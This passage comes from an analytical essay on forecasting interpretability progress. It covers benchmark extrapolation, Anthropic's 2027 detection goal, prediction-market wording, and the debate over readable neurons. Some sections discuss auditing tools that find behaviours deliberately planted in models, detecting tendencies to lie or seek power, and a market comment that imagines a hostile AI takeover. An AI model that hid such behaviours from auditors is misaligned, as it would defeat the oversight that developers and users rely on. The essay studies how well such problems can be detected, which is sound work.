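The slowed trend came within two points of the actual results on both tests. But the slowdowns of 60% and 75% were guesses, so the accuracy depended as much on judgement as on the trend. It also depended on the starting point, since the same method would have given 78.3%, eight points too low, if it had started from the official MMLU record of 67.5%.

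The crowd on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, did slightly better than Steinhardt. Hypermind's forecasters, who had expected faster progress on MATH than Steinhardt did in 2021, did worst this time, so methods of asking experts vary greatly in quality. In a separate tournament, AI specialists also seemed to do better on these two benchmarks than superforecasters, who have a proven record on questions of all kinds. In the first stage, the superforecasters gave a 5% chance that the MATH score would exceed 55% by 2024, although Minerva had reached 50.3% at about the time they answered.

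Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, however, finds specialists and the other group about equally accurate across the tournament as a whole, based on 169 participants and 38 questions that resolved by mid-2025. Knowing the field probably helps most when a new result has just changed the starting point for a forecast.

Forecasts of AI capability have since erred in both directions. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, the median forecasts of 421 people were close on most benchmarks but 20 points too low on Cybench, a set of hacking tasks. In *Hurtling through 2026*, a post on the blog Planned Obsolescence, the blog's author admits that a January forecast of how long a software task AI could complete already looked too cautious by early March. By contrast, *2025 in AI predictions*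 finds that notable public predictions about 2025 mostly overestimated AI, but notes that people who expect dramatic progress are more likely to make such predictions.

The best robust accuracy score rose by 10.9 points a year from 2018 to 2020, but that pace did not continue. Extending it to June 2022 would have given about 82%, far above both the forecasters' 70.4% and the actual 66.6%. The forecasters were clearly more accurate than the trend, but a forecast of no change would have been more accurate still. The size of verified networks similarly grew rapidly until 2022 but has not increased since.

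The starting year can also determine the forecast. The RobustBench record has stood at 73.71% since 2024. Extrapolating the average yearly gain to the end of 2027 gives 77.4% if the average starts in 2018, 75.0% if it starts in 2020, and no change if it starts in 2024. A median forecast of about 75% is reasonable. The distribution should extend further above the median than below it, because AI systems now do more of the research and the record can fall only if someone finds a stronger attack.

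### The aim for 2027

Company leaders have set much more ambitious targets for interpretability than any contest has covered. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Amodei wrote that Anthropic had a goal of getting to "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He gave a prediction separately, writing that he "would bet strongly in favor" of interpretability becoming a sophisticated and reliable way to diagnose problems in very advanced AI within 5 to 10 years, or between 2030 and 2035. News stories often treat the 2027 goal as a prediction.

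The two dates are consistent if the first is a target that Anthropic might well miss. Amodei attributed the urgency to the speed of AI progress rather than the speed of interpretability research. He thought that AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. A deadline based on when a result will be needed is weak evidence that it will be ready by then. In the same year, Sharkey and colleagues wrote that researchers still had to solve many open problems before the field could deliver many of its practical benefits.

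Amodei comes closest to a test of success in the essay when he describes a "brain scan" for leading models, a check-up with a high probability of finding a wide range of problems, including tendencies to lie or seek power and weaknesses that let users get around a model's safeguards. Measuring this would require a list of problems in a leading model, established without the tools under test. "Most" would then mean more than half of the list. "Reliably" should also require few false alarms, because a tool that flags everything would detect every problem. The tools would also have to find problems that ordinary testing misses for interpretability to deserve the credit.

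By this standard, the goal is unmet as of December 2026. Tools that read or change a model's internal activity clearly helped with only one of the four groups of AuditBench models, and the three such tools tested on behaviour that nobody had planted did not help. Anthropic uses interpretability in its assessments of new models, but its interpretability team has since shifted to work that can be applied to safety sooner.

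"By 2027" could mean by the first or the last day of that year. The goal will almost certainly be missed if the deadline is 1 January. If the deadline is 31 December, a 10% chance that an outside test shows success seems reasonable, mainly because AI systems can now run many of the experiments. The chance that Anthropic announces success is higher, perhaps 25%, because the company can decide what "reliably" and "most" mean.

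In *Mapping the Mind of a Neural Net*, an interview published by the venture-capital firm Sequoia Capital, Eric Ho, a founder of Goodfire, predicts that researchers will fully decode neural networks by 2028. If "fully" requires a complete explanation of a leading model, the prediction is easy to refute and should get a probability of 1% or less.

### What markets and surveys have asked

Most prediction markets on interpretability are tiny, so they may not provide the more careful forecasts that markets should. Many are on Manifold, a site where people bet play money and anyone can write a question and judge its outcome.

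The clearest resolved example is a 2023 Manifold market with eight traders, *By 2025, percent of 200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability solved?* Neel Nanda had published the list of problems in December 2022. In September 2024, with about three months to go, the market's forecast was 23%. It resolved at 14%, or 28 problems.

Twelve of the 200 problems already had work attached when the market opened in July 2023. If the list had started from zero, the same rate would have given about 21% by the deadline, so the trend was too high here as well. The market's title is misleading because the rule counted every problem that the list showed as having "existing work", whether or not anyone had solved it. A result that nobody added to the list would not have counted.

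The largest market by far, Manifold's *By the end of 2026, will we have transparency into any useful...*, had 789 traders and stood at 26% in May 2026. It resolves "yes" only if researchers find a pattern inside a language model whose meaning would have been unfamiliar to AI and cognitive science in 2006. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on the dangers of AI, decides whether a finding qualifies. The rules exclude some impressive possibilities, such as a map of places that a model builds for itself, because programmers had used spatial coordinates long before 2006. The large number of traders makes the price a better estimate of Yudkowsky's verdict, but his verdict isn't a standard measure of progress.

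Other questions measure activity or revenue, which can grow without researchers being able to tell whether a model is deceptive. By October 2024, 75 people had answered Metaculus' *How many e-prints on AI Safety, Interpretability or Explainability will be published*, which covers papers from 2021 to 2026. Their median forecast was about 6,970, and the middle half ran from 4,657 to 10,220. In a Manifold market on the largest annual revenue a single company will get from mechanistic interpretability in 2028, 16 traders put the chance of at least $10 million at about 64%. Its creator will settle the market in 2030 by a "best estimate".

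*Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress* (2023) argues that questions about AI are rarely tied to a decision, and cites another Metaculus question about the number of papers. A safety team choosing between an interpretability tool and ordinary testing would learn much more from a forecast of which method will find more flaws.

For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025), Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers in 2023. They asked some of them whether users of typical leading AI systems in 2028 would be able to know the true reasons for a system's choices. Only about 20% of those who answered gave this better than even odds. The survey included far more people than most prediction markets do, but they had no stake in being right. It will also be hard to check in 2028 whether an explanation gives the "true reasons".

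People seem to have made hardly any public forecasts about neural network verification, even though the annual competition publishes results that would settle many forecasting questions without extra work.

### "Solved" when researchers agree

Poor wording can make a forecast almost impossible to interpret. In April 2026, Manifold's *What percentage of mechanistic interpretability is solved for GPT-2?* stood at 33%, with eight traders and a closing date in 2055. The rules allow only a "yes", and only once the research community "widely agrees" that it fully understands the model's internal operations. The 33% therefore doesn't mean that researchers understand a third of GPT-2, although the title suggests it does.

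The 33% may not be the probability of that event either. Under the rules, the question stays open until researchers agree, whatever the year, so it can never resolve "no". The closing date in 2055 doesn't settle what happens to the bets if researchers still disagree by then. A trader who correctly buys "yes" might still wait decades for a payout, which lowers the price worth paying today. One commenter pointed out that the title and the rules describe different questions and suggested cancelling the market.

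Even with a deadline, the market's central phrase would remain unclear. Nobody keeps a list of the research community's members or polls them, and they disagree about what understanding a model means, as the dispute over ambitious interpretability shows. The market lists papers in leading journals, statements by laboratories and benchmark studies as signs of agreement, but it has no rule for cases where these conflict. Researchers may also lose interest in GPT-2, a 2019 model, before enough of them have studied it to agree.

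Another market, on whether researchers would have a fully understandable model by 2028, was unclear about who had to understand it. A commenter asked how the market would resolve if a hostile AI took over and then solved interpretability for itself. The market's creator thought that work done largely by AI assistants should count, but that a solution found after a takeover should lead to "no" or a cancelled market. The creator would also cancel the market if people first reached a safe future without interpretability and solved it later. The creator wanted to find out whether interpretability was a good direction for research, and these rules follow from that aim more than from the question's wording.

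Another participant expected the answer to be "no" but still thought the research worthwhile, because a rigorous study of small systems could show whether the assumptions behind current tools are right. A low price on this market therefore wouldn't be enough to decide whether to fund the work. The creator replied that a market needs a clear cutoff somewhere, and invited the critic to write a better question.

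### How to write a question that can be settled

Some capability questions already have good rules. Manifold's *What will be the best score on Cybench by December 31st 2025?* specifies the original 40 tasks and the website that will supply the result. It allows extra software tools but rules out unfair advantages over the human participants, such as internet access they lacked. It also requires that the computing cost no more than paying a person to do the same task equally well.

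The details of a forecasting question's rules can change its outcome. In 2023 a paper reported a MATH score roughly ten points above the official 69.6%, but Steinhardt's rules excluded it because its training had used forbidden data. Soon after the deadline, a version of GPT-4 that could run code reached 84.3%, and people argued about whether it should count because the question's text did not mention calculators. Steinhardt also called it "perhaps a bit sketchy" to make a forecast and then judge its outcome, which is a good reason to name an independent judge.

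Take the vague question "Will interpretability reliably detect most model problems by 2027?" A version that someone could settle might read as follows:

> By 31 December 2027, will METR or Britain's AI Security Institute publish a test on the 56 original AuditBench models in which an AI auditor, using tools that read or change a model's internal activity, correctly names the planted behaviour in more than half of its investigations? The auditor's success rate must also be at least 15 percentage points higher than when it uses only the best text-based tools. It gets one answer per investigation and must report "nothing planted" in at least 90% of runs on unmodified copies of the base model. If neither publishes such a test by then, the answer is "no".

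Using the same auditor for both results keeps general AI progress from being mistaken for progress in interpretability. The text-based tools are a demanding baseline because one of them had the highest success rate in the original study. Allowing only one answer makes the task harder than it was in AuditBench, which allowed ten guesses. The unmodified copies show whether the auditor reports flaws in every model it examines.

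The new question is narrower than Amodei's aim, because tools that find planted flaws in these models might still miss natural problems in Anthropic's newest model. A question about that model would be more relevant, but an outsider would need private access and an independent way of knowing which problems it has. It is usually better to write several narrow questions than one broad question that nobody can settle.

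The last rule also lowers the probability, because the answer is "no" if nobody runs the test. Suppose a forecaster gives a 30% chance that either organisation will publish it and a 15% chance that the tools will pass if one does. The forecast should then be 4.5% (30% × 15%). Cancelling the question when no test appears would let people forecast the 15% directly, and a separate question could cover whether anyone runs the test.

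## A worked case: the claim that most neurons in language models are readable

In October 2026 Nick Cammarata of Goodfire argued in a 26,000-word essay that researchers can read most of a neural network's neurons directly, without first training a sparse autoencoder to untangle them. He calls this a working hypothesis. For half of the twelve interpretability claims judged earlier, the main test came about ten months or more after the claim, but several groups published results relevant to this one within two months.

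### A new reading of old neurons

The essay begins with the field's most famous polysemantic neuron, which responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars in the image classifier InceptionV1. Newsroom America reported in *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) that Cammarata, who worked on the original studies, now thinks the neuron detects a V shape common to both. In 2019 he and Chris Olah found a circuit in which a car detector seemed to spread into a set of dog neurons. They concluded that the network was storing the car there for later neurons to recover. Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads that combination, and he knows of no second published example.

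InceptionV1's last layer was a bigger problem, because researchers could make sense of almost none of its neurons. They attributed this to superposition, but Cammarata attributes it to flaws in the network's design, which overloaded the late layers, and to weak tools, which made those layers seem harder to interpret than they were. When he trained a version of the same size on the same data, with ordinary design improvements, he found 99% to 100% of the last layer's neurons easy to interpret.

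Cammarata then trained versions of the network across a 300-fold range of sizes. A small network had one neuron for many kinds of car, while a larger one had separate neurons for particular kinds. If superposition were the explanation, the smallest networks should have packed the most unrelated things into each neuron. This experiment is the best evidence in the essay because the two explanations predict different results. Cammarata himself judged what counts as easy to interpret, but he has put the network online for others to inspect.

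The famous neuron was never strong evidence for superposition. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* quotes a glossary in which Neel Nanda points out that superposition among neurons implies polysemantic neurons, but not the other way round. Explaining one neuron away is therefore little evidence about other networks. AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, also provides evidence against explaining networks through their neurons. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* reports that the main axes of variation in AlexNet's activity gave more complete explanations than its neurons did, and that people found them easier to understand. Cammarata could reply that AlexNet is another old design.

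For language models, he proposes "recursive generalization", in which a neuron comes to detect new patterns during training, each extending an earlier one. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually also "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw the neuron only after training might call it polysemantic.

### What the 90% counts

The most quoted figure concerns Qwen3-32B, an open language model with 32 billion parameters. Neurons in such models differ slightly from the ReLU neurons described earlier. Each one multiplies two numbers that it computes from its input, so its activation can be strongly positive or strongly negative. It then adds

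activation × w

to the running total that later layers read, where w is a list of numbers fixed by training. A negative activation pushes that total in the opposite direction from a positive one. A neuron pole is one of these two signs, so every neuron has two poles.

Cammarata estimates from preliminary audits that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7% have two related jobs, and he does not yet understand another 2% to 4%. A neuron with two unrelated jobs, one for each sign, would count as two poles with one main job each. If a neuron's poles were independent, only 81% of neurons (0.9 × 0.9) would have one main job at each pole.

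Cammarata acknowledges that the number is soft because it depends on how weak an activation has to be before the auditor ignores it, and on what counts as one thing. For example, a neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Some apparent exceptions arose because the auditing tool used only the preceding text, so it didn't detect that the neuron was predicting the word "boat". When he counts only strong activations, in small samples, he estimates that closer to 97% of poles aren't arbitrary mixtures. He says he included a single score mainly because early readers felt lost without one.

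In 2023 an OpenAI project that Cammarata had started found about 1.7% of neurons in a much older model interpretable by its most generous measure. Models and tools have both improved since then, but the standard for calling a neuron interpretable has also changed, so the rise from 1.7% to 90% doesn't measure progress.

### The reception

The essay spread quickly. Newsroom America's summary of an MIT Technology Review article mentions one researcher who called the essay a major moment in scientific history and another who called it the most important AI paper of the year. On 16 October, the Chinese technology site Leiphone announced in a headline that AI is not a black box and that 99% of neurons are clearly visible. The essay gives a similar figure for one layer of a redesigned image classifier.

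Chris Potts of Stanford University said the essay was little more than a hunch and made none of the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's inner workings, and thought the essay would mislead the public about the state of the field. Nanda, whose team at Google DeepMind had given up ambitious reverse-engineering a year earlier, found the work interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the big picture. Cammarata agreed that some readers had taken his claims too far, and said it was still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

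Hilton's 0.01% and Cammarata's 90% can both be right, because a label describes what one neuron responds to, while a model's inner workings include how hundreds of thousands of neurons process a single word together.

Goodfire also has a commercial reason to promote this result. According to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye*, OpenAI held talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership, and Altman was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. This incentive makes a favourable follow-up paper more likely whether or not the claim is true, though it is not evidence that the results are wrong.

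### The companion paper

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), including Cammarata, published the follow-up, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, on 10 November. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which has 35 billion parameters, although the promise in the essay was for more detail on models with trillions. The model is a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token (a word or word fragment) to a few of many small networks called experts.

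The team first asked how many neurons matter at once. In each layer, the chosen experts have 4,096 neurons in total. When the team kept only the 320 strongest for each token and set the other 92.2% to zero, the model's loss rose by 2.9%.

That is less modest than it sounds. If the original loss was 2, it rose to 2.058, and the "Chinchilla" formula used earlier for autoencoders gives

[(2 − 1.69) / (2.058 − 1.69)]^6.5 = 0.33,

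so the trimmed model would perform like one trained with about a third of the computation. It is still a good result, because the autoencoders in Bushnaq's estimates did worse than a tenth when inserted into a single layer. But it shows only that few neurons matter for each token, not that people can read them.

For readability, Tigges and colleagues traced which earlier neurons drive each neuron and which later ones use its output, then grouped these patterns into "modes". Most neurons had a single mode, or one that mattered far more than the rest. Some neurons, they concede, are genuinely polysemantic. AI agents then wrote a description of each neuron, and the team tested the descriptions in three ways:

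- A judge model used them to tell passages that activate the neuron from random text, with 95% accuracy.
- Activity simulated from the description repaired 73% of the repairable damage from switching the neuron off. This covers only strong activations.
- Agents wrote new text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a sample of 10 billion tokens.

The first test is easy because it uses random text, on which even a loose label would do well. High accuracy can also hide many false alarms. Suppose a neuron fires strongly in 100 of 10,000 passages, and the judge misclassifies 5% of those passages and 5% of the rest. It will flag 95 passages correctly and 495 incorrectly, so only 16% of the flagged passages strongly activate the neuron. The 73% figure is more informative, because a vague label would repair little.

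### Tests by other people

In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, the pseudonymous group inneratom-ai (2026) repeated the trimming experiment on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. They allowed the same 2.9% rise in loss and measured how many neurons each model had to keep. Larger models needed a smaller share, which fell from 37.9% to 21.5% across the Gemma 3 family. But the total number of neurons grew 36-fold across that family, so the number needed for each token rose from about 14,000 to 286,000.

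| Family | Growth in parameters | Growth in neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 100-fold | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 23-fold | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 7-fold | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 4-fold | 1.4-fold |

These are all dense models, which have no router and use every neuron on every token, and they need a much larger share of their neurons than Goodfire's 7.8%. That figure also excludes the "shared expert", a part of each layer that is always on and that Goodfire did not trim. With the shared expert included, the Goodfire model keeps about 18% of its active neurons, although 12% would be enough if the selection covered all of them. In two other mixture-of-experts models, much of the apparent tidiness came from the router, which had already sorted the tokens. The group hasn't yet checked whether this happens in the model Goodfire used.

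The study's title overstates its results, as Leiphone's headline did. A model can need 286,000 neurons for one token and still have a clear label for each. The study mainly makes it less likely that people can follow what those neurons do together. inneratom-ai has announced a labelling study that will test the 90% figure directly.

The best independent support comes from *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), by two researchers at Anthropic, one of whom did the work in the company's fellowship programme. The paper examines what a neuron adds to the model's output as well as what activates it. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires for a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. It promotes the word "John" both times, although it looks polysemantic from its activations alone. In the sampled cases,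 neurons added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. Shone and Dunlap identified those concepts with the Jacobian lens, a tool only a few months old.

The same example shows how a label can mislead. An existing automated description of what activates the neuron does not mention John, so nobody could have used it to predict the neuron's effect. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained one direction that steers a model on four different tasks, depending on how strongly he applied it. A neuron also adds a fixed direction at varying strengths, so a label that is right at one strength could be wrong at another. However, Hewitt trained his direction to behave this way, and ordinary neurons may not.

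In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linda Linsefors (2026) thinks both sides of the dispute may be partly right, because superposition could occur in one part of a transformer and not in another. She expects something like it in the residual stream, the running total that all the layers share, where the need for compression is much greater. She doesn't expect it in the neurons, which sit in blocks called MLPs. She thinks superposition everywhere would create too much interference, and correcting the errors would probably take more resources than it saved. She adds that a Goodfire method for splitting up a model's parameters found fewer active parts in the MLPs than there are neurons, whereas she would expect more if the neurons were in superposition.

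If she is right, readable neurons cover only part of the network. Goodfire's chief technology officer, Dan Balsam, seems to agree. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*, he describes the MLPs as already fairly tractable but expects researchers to need other tools for the residual stream and attention.

Two studies bear on whether neurons form circuits that people can follow. Arora and colleagues traced addition in a model with 8 billion parameters to 28 neurons in one layer, and their paper has since passed peer review at ICML. In November, *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) replaced hand-picked tasks with an automatic search for groups of neurons that act together. One group of six neurons handles the word "an". Removing the six changed the model's predictions greatly, by a median KL divergence (a standard measure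 of difference) of 4.99. Keeping them and four always-on neurons, while removing every other neuron in the same six layers, changed the predictions by only 0.053. Choosing "an" is far simpler than most of the behaviors people worry about.

### Four claims and their odds

The hope that readable neurons will make AI safer depends on four claims: that people can label most neuron poles, that the labels predict what the model does, that people can follow circuits of labelled neurons, and that doing so exposes hidden problems. Each estimate below is the probability that a claim would survive a serious outside test, given that the claims before it have survived theirs. Each estimate updates a base rate given earlier using likelihood ratios, which are judgements.

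**Labels.** The estimate starts at 70%, the rate suggested for a little-known result on a single model, because the audits are preliminary. Goodfire would probably have published a favourable companion paper if the claim were true (90%) and quite possibly if it were false (60%), so the paper has a likelihood ratio of 1.5. Shone and Dunlap's result warrants a ratio of 2 because they used another model and another method. The odds become 7/3 × 1.5 × 2 = 7, or about 88%. The inneratom-ai study didn't test labels, so it doesn't change this estimate.

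Broad interpretability claims survived at least in part 67% of the time, which gives starting odds of 2 to 1. The 73% repair figure gets a likelihood ratio of 1.5, and Hewitt's result and the "John" label together get 0.5. The final odds are 2 × 1.5 × 0.5 = 1.5, so the predicted chance that this claim survives at least in part is 60%.

**Circuits.** Following the computation behind most ordinary answers would fall between partial and full survival, and full survival had a rate of 8%. One third is a reasonable prior probability, which gives prior odds of 1/2. With a likelihood ratio of 2 for the two circuit studies and 0.6 for the rising number of neurons per token, the odds are 1/2 × 2 × 0.6 = 0.6, a probability of 38%.

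**Hidden problems.** A tool that had succeeded only on planted flaws had a 20% to 33% chance of helping with natural ones. Neurons are now in that position. Shone and Dunlap's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026) reports that neurons help an auditor find behaviours planted by further training, partly by comparing each neuron with its counterpart in the original model. As detectors of harmful text, neurons beat keyword search but usually did worse than trained classifiers. The starting probability of 25% already includes the success with planted flaws, so that success doesn't raise the estimate again. But earlier tools failed on natural behaviours because they didn't connect cause and effect, which a circuit that people can follow would do. A likelihood ratio of 2 for this raises the odds from 1/3 to 2/3, a probability of 40%.

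The sceptic and the optimist in the table start from opposite ends of the ranges given earlier and interpret the same evidence differently. Each cell shows the starting probability, the likelihood ratios and the resulting probability.

| Claim | Sceptic | Middle estimate | Optimist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels | 59%; 1.1 and 1.5; **70%** | 70%; 1.5 and 2; **88%** | 93%; 2 and 3; **99%** |
| Prediction | 44%; 1.1 and 0.3; **21%** | 67%; 1.5 and 0.5; **60%** | 86%; 2 and 0.8; **91%** |
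| Circuits | 8%; 1.5 and 0.4; **5%** | 33%; 2 and 0.6; **38%** | 67%; 3 and 0.9; **84%** |
| Hidden problems | 20%; 1; **20%** | 25%; 2; **40%** | 33%; 4; **67%** |
| All four | **0.1%** | **8%** | **50%** |

The argument online was mostly about labels, which hardly affect the result. Replacing the middle column's label estimate with the sceptic's or the optimist's changes the forecast from 8% to 6% or 9%. Doing the same with the circuits estimate changes it to 1% or 18%. Learning that the true share of clean poles is 80% instead of 90% should therefore barely change the forecast, while a convincing study of circuits in a large model should change it a lot.

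Neurons might also expose hidden problems without anyone following circuits. Suppose the chance is 20% if labels predict behaviour but circuits stay out of reach, and 5% if labels don't predict behaviour. The total is then

0.079 + (0.525 × 0.625 × 0.20) + (0.475 × 0.05) = 0.17,

where 0.525 is the chance that the first two claims both hold. So a question about detection alone should start at about 17%, and 8% is right only for the whole chain. One result already points to this shorter route. Shone and Dunlap used neurons to examine public models that other researchers had trained to forget dangerous knowledge about hacking, and most of the methods seemed to hide the knowledge instead of removing it.

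### Two questions to forecast

The first question tests the 90% figure, with the thresholds that the essay leaves open:

> Will a team with no Goodfire staff publish a study by 31 December 2027 that finds one main job for at least 80% of the neuron poles it samples? The sample must contain at least 500 randomly chosen poles from two or more dense open language models, each with at least 7 billion parameters. The team must publish its activation threshold and its definition of "one main job" before drawing the sample. Judges must also rate random mixtures of neurons without knowing which items are mixtures, and the mixtures must score at least 20 points lower. A preprint counts. If no such study appears, the answer is "no".

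The random mixtures guard against a lenient judge, who can find a common theme in almost anything. A 60% chance that someone runs a study meeting these rules seems fair, since AI agents can do most of the labelling. If someone does, the chance of a "yes" is perhaps 55%, well below 88%, because a "yes" requires 80% of poles instead of a simple majority. The forecast is 0.60 × 0.55, or 33%.

inneratom-ai's labelling study is the next evidence to watch. It might settle the question itself. If it finds at least 80% but breaks one of the rules, a likelihood ratio of 3 would raise the 55% to 79% and the forecast to 47%. A result below 80%, with a ratio of 0.5, would lower the forecast to 23%.

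The second question concerns safety, and borrows the test that Karvonen and colleagues used for behaviours nobody had planted:

> By 31 December 2027, will a team with no Goodfire staff publish a test in which labelled neurons help an AI agent predict whether a given change to the prompt will alter such a behaviour? The test must cover at least 200 of these behaviours in an open language model with at least 20 billion parameters. The agent with the neurons must be at least 10 percentage points more accurate than the same agent without them, and neither may run the model on the changed prompt. Autoencoder features and other trained substitutes do not count as neurons. If no such test appears, the answer is "no".

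Without the rule about substitutes, the question could resolve "yes" because of a different technique. For instance, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that agents using natural language autoencoders beat the baselines on an auditing benchmark, sometimes without seeing the target model's training data.

The forecast is 7%, from a 40% chance that anyone runs the test and a 17% chance that neurons pass it. If Goodfire announced a success on a similar test of its own, the ratio of 1.9 estimated earlier for company self-reports would raise the 17% to 28% and the forecast to 11%. If an outside group such as METR committed to running the test, the 40% might become 90%, and that alone would raise the forecast from 7% to 15%. The group's choice of prompts would matter too. testingthewaters (2026) points out in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* that safety researchers wanted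 interpretability for novel behaviour in unexpected situations, so a pass on everyday prompts should move a forecast about dangerous behaviour much less than a pass on unusual ones.
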